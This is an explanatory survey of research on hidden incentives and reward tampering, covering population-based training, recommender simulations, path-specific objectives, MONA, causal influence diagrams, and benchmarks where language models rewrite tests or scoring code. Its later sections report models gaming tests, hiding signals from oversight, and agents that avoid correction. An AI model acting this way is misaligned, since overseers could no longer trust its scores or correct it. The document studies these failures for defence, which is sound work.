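Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the reward by 1/2 on the current step and raises it by 1 on the next. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A single defection in a long run of cooperation gains 1/2 immediately and loses 1 on the next step, a net loss of 1/2.

With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent passes the test if it defects every time. Defecting earns less reward in the long run, but the designers asked for a learner that ignores the long run. If the agent cooperates, something in the training has let rewards beyond the current step influence its behaviour.

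### What population-based training does to a myopic learner

Plain myopic learners almost never showed the unwanted behaviour in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. After each *interval* (a fixed number of steps), it ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate.

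This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer loop of learning adjusts an inner one. Engineers use it to tune a learner's settings, but the copies include its parameters too, so the outer loop also selects for behaviour directly. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had pointed out in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that meta-learning during deployment could create a hidden incentive to cause shift.

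When population-based training was added, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. They failed more often in larger populations and with shorter intervals. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by sacrificing current performance, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

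The outer loop's longer horizon may be part of the explanation. The inner learner updates at every step, but the outer loop ranks learners only after a whole interval, by which time an earlier sacrifice may have led to a gain. The horizon can't explain everything, though, because learners failed even with an interval of one step.

The other explanation is that a learner's behavior on one step is correlated with its behavior on the step before. In these tests the outer loop ranks learners by how they perform on the last step of each interval. Suppose one learner in the supervised test predicts 0.6 for y₂. Its parameters barely change between steps, so it almost certainly predicted about 0.6 on the previous step too, and y₁ now has no variance. Its average loss is 1.36, compared with 1 + σ² for a learner that predicts 0. If σ² is 1, the outer loop will tend to copy the learner that predicts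 0.6, even though its prediction for y₂ is worse.

Krueger and colleagues trace the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma, starting with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One agent switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step, the second agent also earns 1/2 because its previous action was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −1/2 because its previous action was to defect. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three agents earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. A newly copied cooperator earns −1 on its first step and ranks last, but the outer loop only replaces it with another cooperator, so defection dies out.

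Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately by looking for algorithms that had only one of the features. To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced the outer loop with one that adjusts the agent's parameters to raise total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as that explanation predicts.

For the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has brought. With γ at 0, the estimate is the action's average reward. The agent picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous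 step too, so its average for cooperation stays near 0, while an agent that usually defects mostly gets −1/2.

In failing runs, the two estimates stay close. While the agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise the estimate for defection. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 a step, and the estimate falls again. In three of five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

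That figure makes this look more common than it is. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and all 30 had a specially arranged start. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and set the action before its first move to "cooperate". Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect. With it, some agents learned to cooperate, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The result shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence about how often agents would behave non-myopically in ordinary use.

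In practice, a team risks hiding an incentive without knowing it. If a recommender behaves well only because its training happens to be short-sighted, someone who later adds an automatic tuner to improve accuracy could completely change its behaviour without changing its measured accuracy.

### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often those users visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At each step, one user visits, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the user clicks according to their interests. Showing the article then changes the loyalty of that user type in proportion to its interest in the article, which changes the mix of users who visit. It also raises that user type's interest in that type of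 article relative to the others.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners in each, with and without population-based training, and started the matching trials from the same random seeds. The outer loop of population-based training selected for accuracy every ten steps.

Accuracy improved faster with population-based training. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience.

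In this simulation, showing any article raises interest in it, so every recommender causes some shift. Population-based training might have increased the shift just by producing more accurate recommenders, which show the same people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compare recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

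The result held for other settings of the simulation as long as all user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual users' interests. The paper calls the model an extremely crude representation of reality, and the simulation's numbers are not estimates for any actual site.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy on each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's rankings of the population, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

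In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the extra 1 now goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. Since population-based training selects on relative performance, helping a competitor hurts the learner's own chance of being selected. The method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in plain learners in both unit tests, and it prevented Q-learning from settling into cooperation. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

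Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, had no noticeable effect on the speed or amount of shift in the recommender simulation under population-based training. The copies began with identical users, but the users in each copy changed in response to the articles shown there. After a while, the best recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another, so a learner that kept moving between copies had trouble learning at all.

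In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a version of the simulation. Context swapping at first seemed to reduce the change in users' interests, because constantly moving the learners between environments slowed learning. Later the moves improved accuracy, apparently by preventing the learners from overfitting to one environment, and users' interests ended up changing more.

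### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose changing the objective instead. Their method applies to what they call *delicate state*, a part of the environment that deliberate influence can easily harm and that is hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, but designers can try to ensure that it gets no reward for changing them.

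A *path-specific objective* does this by scoring an action as if it had no effect on the delicate state. If a is the action, Z the delicate state and U the total reward, the agent maximizes

U(a, with Z as it would have been under a default action).

The action keeps all its other effects. The proof that this removes the incentive uses a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, to check that no path leads from the action through Z to the reward.

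In a small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If training treats the person's position as delicate, it scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. The short path is then worth 0, so the agent takes the long one.

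A rule against pushing would work as well in this example, but the path-specific agent also responds sensibly to events it didn't aim to cause. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this by making 10% of the agent's actions random. The agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, and its reward averaged 1.43.

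The method needs an estimate of what the delicate state would have been. Designers can simulate it under a policy they trust, use a rule for how it normally changes, or hold it at its starting value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three in the recommender simulation, with users' interests as the delicate state. When they held the state fixed, the outer loop scored each recommender against users' initial interests. If a recommender had raised some users' chance of clicking football stories from 30% to 50%, the outer loop would still have used 30% for those users.

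Over 100 random seeds, each version reduced the drift in interests with little harm to accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none eliminated the drift. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed the simulated users' interests somewhat, because these users come to like whatever they see.

The method's main assumption is that the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm through side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already encounter many different influences. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalizing. A recommender could then radicalize that user just by making good recommendations, and removing the incentive to change beliefs wouldn't help.

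The outcome also depends on what the designer treats as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regarded building loyalty through good service as legitimate, so they left loyalty out of the delicate state, and it kept changing at about the same rate. On the news site, a recommender trained this way would have no incentive to alter anyone's tastes, but it could still raise its click rate by losing the 300 readers whose tastes were hard to predict.

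Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general determine the quantity the agent should maximize, because it depends on how a reader would click if the default stories had shaped her tastes while the actual stories had shaped everything else about her situation. No such reader exists, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. They also need a causal graph of the setting and a way to observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state is a person's beliefs.

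### Penalties on changes in preference

A path-specific objective doesn't penalize the agent for side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a recommender would change people's preferences before it is deployed, and penalizing changes that look unsafe, including accidental ones.

They name a few *safe shifts* and treat large departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad change. One crude choice is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they use to approximate how preferences would develop without any recommender.

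The training objective then has three parts, which the experiments weight equally. The first is engagement, the value of the chosen items under users' current preferences. The second is the items' value under users' initial preferences. The third is their value under the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that has led users to like something new scores well on the first part and badly on the other two.

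Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users who choose more predictably when they hold certain preferences. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The researchers compared myopic training with reinforcement learning (RL) for long-term engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
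|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the RL recommender got the most engagement and pushed nearly all users towards one set of preferences. The myopic recommender had no long-term incentive to influence users, but it still moved them in the same direction, to a much smaller degree.

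The penalty kept users' preferences closer to both baselines. The higher sums are less impressive because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum. Engagement under RL also fell considerably, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight.

Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. A real site would have to estimate this, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model infers preferences from choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overrated the worse one. For unpenalized RL trained inside the model, the estimated sum was 7.17, more than double the true sum of 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. A site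 that used such a model to check recommenders before launch might rank them correctly and still underestimate how much a manipulative one would change people.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users may change in more complicated ways. The penalty will also discourage some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts can be complete.

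A neutral baseline may not exist. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue from research in psychology and economics that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system that structures interaction always has some influence on them. This applies even to a random recommender. Asking people what they want can also affect the answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Some attempts to change preferences are welcome, such as anti-smoking campaigns. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop over time instead of treating them as fixed targets. Somebody would still have to decide which changes are acceptable. The experimental support for both path-specific objectives and preference penalties also seems to come mainly from simulations like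 the ones above.

### Myopic training with foresight from an overseer

Researchers have more recently tested myopic training with language models. A purely myopic system can't learn from delayed rewards, so it is poorly suited to tasks that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to get around this with *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which an overseer supplies the foresight. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Training maximizes the total for that action alone, so later rewards never reinforce earlier actions.

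In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. When it writes the code, the tests are part of its input and determine its reward. The reward for writing the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem.

Under ordinary RL, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced how the model wrote them. The model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the measured reward was lower but the code did better on the separate tests. This pattern held across ten random seeds. The setting was somewhat artificial, since Farquhar, Varma and colleagues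 had instructed the model to write incorrect code at the start so that training would have something to improve.

The approval score must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each case from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the correct decision in this artificial dataset, and ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. Optimizing a single step doesn't remove the incentive if the reward for that step already includes later consequences. The outer loop in the unit tests undermined myopia in a similar way, and a tuner that selected among MONA models by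 their total reward could presumably reveal the incentive again.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that checks for the inputs in the tests and returns the expected answers. It lowers performance too, because the system learns only those long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

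## Tampering with the reward process

A language model that writes easy tests for its own code influences the reward its later work earns. Everitt and colleagues ask when a reinforcement learning agent has a reason to interfere with its reward process, and which designs remove that reason. They want designs that work however capable the agent becomes. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences.

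### Causal influence diagrams

Their main tool is the *causal influence diagram*, a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into an action shows what information the agent has when it chooses.

In this framework, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. So influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) from an action to a reward. On the news site, one such path runs from the page layout to what readers click, then to the log, then to the reward. Another runs from the layout straight to the log, then to the reward. The designers want the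 recommender to use only the first path, but it can use either. The weather may also affect how many people read the news, but the layout can't change the weather, so the recommender has no instrumental goal to influence it.

Applying the rule to a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and in a particular case the dependence may be zero.

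A second rule is that if every path from a variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a driver wipes the windscreen to see the road better, and the clean glass helps him only through how he then drives.

### Function, feedback and inputs

An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, which is usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat.

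Many systems learn their reward function from people's feedback or receive updates to it. An agent that avoids an update, or replaces it with its own, commits *feedback tampering*. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward function tampering because it changes which reward function the agent ends up with.

*Input tampering* falsifies the information the reward function receives without changing the function itself. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and it stops driving.

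Everitt and colleagues define inappropriate influence in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers expect the implemented reward function to eventually match the intended one, provided certain conditions hold. An agent tampers with the function if it influences it by making one of those conditions fail. For inputs, the designers assume some relationship between the facts and the reward function's inputs, and they allow that relationship to vary within a range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within that range, while a robot that tapes a picture over the lens goes outside it.

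### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At time t, the observed reward is

Rₜ = aₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + bₜ × (rocks in the goal area).

The reward function has two parameters, a and b. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values, which reward rocks and penalize diamonds.

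Each of the two parameters has its own tile on the grid and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The user also has a tile, and sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits it. The designers assume that the agent won't step on the parameter tiles or avoid the user's tile.

A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will observe, so it sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. If the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area, its observed reward is 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

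### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. If Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time, a standard agent at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, while a *current-reward-function* agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

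In the gridworld, this removes the benefit of switching a to +1, because the agent's current reward function gives −1 for a diamond in the goal area even if the tile later changes. Bringing in all three objects is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1, while bringing in only the two rocks is worth 2.

However, the reward function may change before the agent finishes its plan, and the agent will then act on the new function. Agents can handle this in two ways, and which one they use determines whether they accept correction.

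One kind of agent predicts that if it visits the user, its reward function will change, and it will later bring in the diamond and leave the rocks outside. Under its present reward function, that outcome is worth −1, compared with 2 if nobody corrects it, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's current action to its later reward function, then to its later actions, and then to the outcomes that it scores with its present function.

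The other kind ignores the change. It plans as if it will control all its future actions and always follow its present function, so visiting the user doesn't affect how it evaluates any plan. It doesn't avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles. Once the user has corrected it, it gathers diamonds as intended, though it would have to push out any rocks it had already moved into the goal area.

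| Agent | a (diamonds) | b (rocks) | What it brings in | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Anticipates changes | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores changes | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, the agent with the lowest observed reward is the only one that does what the designers want. The agent that protects its reward function does worse by the designers' standard than the one that rewrites it, because the function it protects is wrong.

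An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to seek correction either, or to protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether protection or correction matters more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. They found that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges futures by its current utility function, but that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification might modify itself out of indifference. "Harmless" here means by the agent's current standard, which in the gridworld is at first gathering rocks.

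These results require the reward function to be *private* and *state-based*. A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A state-based reward function scores only the state of the world, not later versions of the reward function. If it scored those versions too, the agent would again have a reason to influence them.

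A third assumption, for the agent that anticipates changes, is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might modify the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that many settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions, and suggest judging case by case how much that matters.

### Learning a reward function the agent can't influence

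An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, so Everitt and colleagues consider agents that plan for corrections but can't gain by influencing them.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward itself. It doesn't know the intended reward function, so it treats what the user tells it as evidence. If it starts with equal probabilities for "diamonds" and "rocks", and its designers have told it that the user's updates are right 95% of the time, it assigns "diamonds" a probability of 95% after the user indicates diamonds. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as it can. It would gain nothing by changing the user's answer, because the answer doesn't change which reward function is intended.

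That argument holds only if the user's data is private to the agent, the data is uninformative about how the world will develop, and the reward doesn't depend on the data. Every path from the data to a reward then runs through the agent's own later actions. By the second rule for diagrams, the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This isn't always benign, since an agent could get more information by forcefully interrogating the user, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

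The method also depends heavily on the 95% figure for the user's reliability. The designers have to specify this figure because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn it from experience. If they had set it at 50%, the agent would have learned nothing from the visit and ignored the correction. An agent whose model assumes the user is acting sensibly towards a goal will also misinterpret data that somebody has corrupted.

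With a *counterfactual reward function*, the designers don't have to specify how reliable the user is. They choose a safe policy, which in the gridworld could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts which reward function it would have received if it had followed that policy, then optimizes that function in the actual world. Under the safe policy, the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so the agent gathers diamonds. The safe policy has the same role as the default action in a path-specific objective.

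This approach needs the same three assumptions as the agent that anticipates changes. It also assumes that the agent can learn how users update reward functions, and that users update them the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. Another weakness is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, if the agent breaks a vase while fetching a diamond and the user adds a penalty for breakage, it may disregard the penalty because it wouldn't have broken the vase under the safe policy of standing still beside the user.

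Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn about the reward function in one of these ways, but would ignore possible future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could switch it off and fix the reward function themselves, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

### Remedies for false inputs

Scoring possible futures with the current reward function doesn't solve input tampering. If the function's only input is a camera image, a convincing fake diamond gets full reward from the current function as well as from a later one.

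In a second version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward function use the same view of four nearby tiles. By visiting certain tiles, the agent can add fake diamonds or rocks to that view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

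The agent also needs its visual input to navigate, which gives it some reason to keep that input accurate. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera that the agent doesn't rely on.

One remedy bases the reward on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. If a fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, the reward function can give reward only while the agent has followed it. In this gridworld, it could require the agent to take one step up, walk to the right and stop. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it's hardly practical, because anyone who could write down the right actions could program them directly. It also doesn't prevent tampering with the reward function, since the original function has no effect on the agent's reward once it has been replaced.

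The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, it earns nothing by filling its view with pictures. The agent has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds because it plans by predicting what it will see. In the gridworld, for example, trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes, and an agent with accurate beliefs can predict what it will see then.

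But the reward function must be able to read those beliefs. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may have an instrumental goal to stop anyone from updating its predictive model. If the reward function is fixed and the model is private, an agent that ignores such changes has no goal to influence them.

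Even with a stable model, an agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is complete, or the agent has no reason to represent this in its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether designers can train agents to have beliefs that are easy to read. None of these designs help if the intended task was badly specified.

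### MONA and the blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same diagrams to MONA, which gives the agent an overseer's approval in place of later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action has paths to every later state and reward, but under MONA no path leads through later states to anything the action is meant to maximize. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

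They test this on input tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step costs 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can score with both boxes.

Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The first earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the second earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, a step that moves a box towards the camera gets a 0.01 penalty and no approval from an overseer who judges each step by how much it helps with the intended task. The point for the second box comes too late to reinforce that step.

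*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data the original team released for a neural-network agent. Ordinary training produced tampering in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Perfect approval is unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without tampering. The researchers could choose that horizon because they could see when the agent blocked the camera, but they might not be able to see subtler tampering.

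Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained to predict whether behaviour was intended. The best run showed no tampering, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the result to too little training, which also gave the agent little chance to learn tampering.

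Safety also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be without seeing what follows. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

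Delegating the prediction to experts is also risky. In the loan experiment, the model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary. Traders in a prediction market might notice this hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why its reward would be high.

### Saying which part is the reward process

None of these methods works without a definition of tampering. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, how actions change the state, and the reward in each state. Everitt and colleagues stress that this isn't enough information to identify tampering.

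The rocks-and-diamonds grid could also be a video game. The parameter tiles would be switches that change what rocks and diamonds are worth, and the user's tile would be a trap that resets them. The states, moves and points would be the same, but stepping on the switches would be good play. It counts as tampering only if the designers add that the parameters represent a reward function and that the agent should neither touch them nor avoid the user.

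The same is true of software. A developer who asks a coding agent to repair a faulty test wants it to change the test file. If she asks it to fix the program, the same edit could be tampering. A detector that reports every edit to a test file can't distinguish these cases without access to her request. If it monitors only the test file, it will also miss changes to the program that reads the test results.

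### Language models that alter their tests

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that language models can tamper with the reward process. According to Heath, it showed that models can progress from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to subtler forms of reward tampering. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that this happened under constructed conditions. The result showed that such behaviour was possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

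*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes cheating easier to identify by giving models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking a rule. Frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally did so more often. A pass doesn't by itself establish tampering, because some ways of cheating leave the tests untouched.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures tampering directly. Its agents train machine-learning models to predict credit risk, recognize images and classify the sentiment of sentences. Each agent works in a folder that also contains the program that computes its score. The benchmark records which files the agent changes or reads, and compares the reported score with one from a clean copy of the scoring program.

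When the agents were told only to improve the score, they edited the scoring program or changed how it reported results in half of the episodes. They never read the held-out test data during training. When the benchmark took the score from clean code outside the folder, none of the edits affected the result. This protection added about 25–31% to the median running time.

The benchmark behind the figure of one half counts any change to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever the reason. The figure is also an average over equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so it could arise if one design always edited the program and the other never did. The runs covered only two language models, a small one (TinyLlama) and a larger one (Qwen). The benchmark didn't train the agents on the reported score, so these edits show what the models do when asked for a higher score, rather than what they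 learn from receiving one.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that edited the scoring program and read the test answers. Protecting the scoring program always stopped the editing but never the reading. Blocking access to the test data had the reverse effect, and only the two measures together stopped both. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, editing the scoring program is tampering with the reward function. Reading the answers leaves the function and its inputs intact, so it is closer to specification gaming, although it breaks a condition the designers relied on.

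### Training with access to the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how tampering develops during reinforcement learning. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and deliberately let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. No prompt suggested this. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

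Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step. Most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' programs couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly went back to solving the problems but rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

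The rewards explain much of this. A model whose programs always compile but solve only 15% of the problems earns an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 points, while successful tampering earns 3.5. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, though Llama did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. The incentive to tamper was present throughout, but whether the models pursued it depended partly on how much they could earn by solving problems.

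Wu and Tang then tried several remedies. In one, they had another language model judge whether each answer exploited the tests, and penalized those that did. For their own method, they used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a pattern of activity inside the model being trained that was associated with taking shortcuts. They then reduced the reward during training for answers in which this pattern was unusually strong.

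| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: tampering | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can overwrite tests, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Can overwrite tests, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Can overwrite tests, penalty from internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Can't overwrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

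Wu and Tang let all the models overwrite the tests when measuring tampering, but not when measuring problem-solving. The penalties helped a lot, but restricting access to the tests during training worked much better on both measures. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, and that their set-up doesn't represent how companies typically configure coding systems.

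A penalty based on a detector also makes the detector part of the reward process. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a capable agent trained this way may learn to avoid detection rather than the behaviour. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. The models in this experiment had only 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps, so the results provide little evidence about how long such a penalty would keep working on a stronger model.

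Tampering also doesn't seem to require much capability. These small models tried to rewrite their tests immediately. They needed practice to succeed, but access to the tests mattered more than sophistication. By contrast, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, place test rewriting and reward tampering at the last of four levels of exploitation, which they expect models to reach as they become more capable.

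### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent is harder to keep away from its tests when its job is to improve the code that runs them. A language-model agent works through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, runs its actions and stores its results. Some systems repeatedly edit their own harness, test each new version and keep the ones that score well, so an edit that falsifies the score can survive into later versions.

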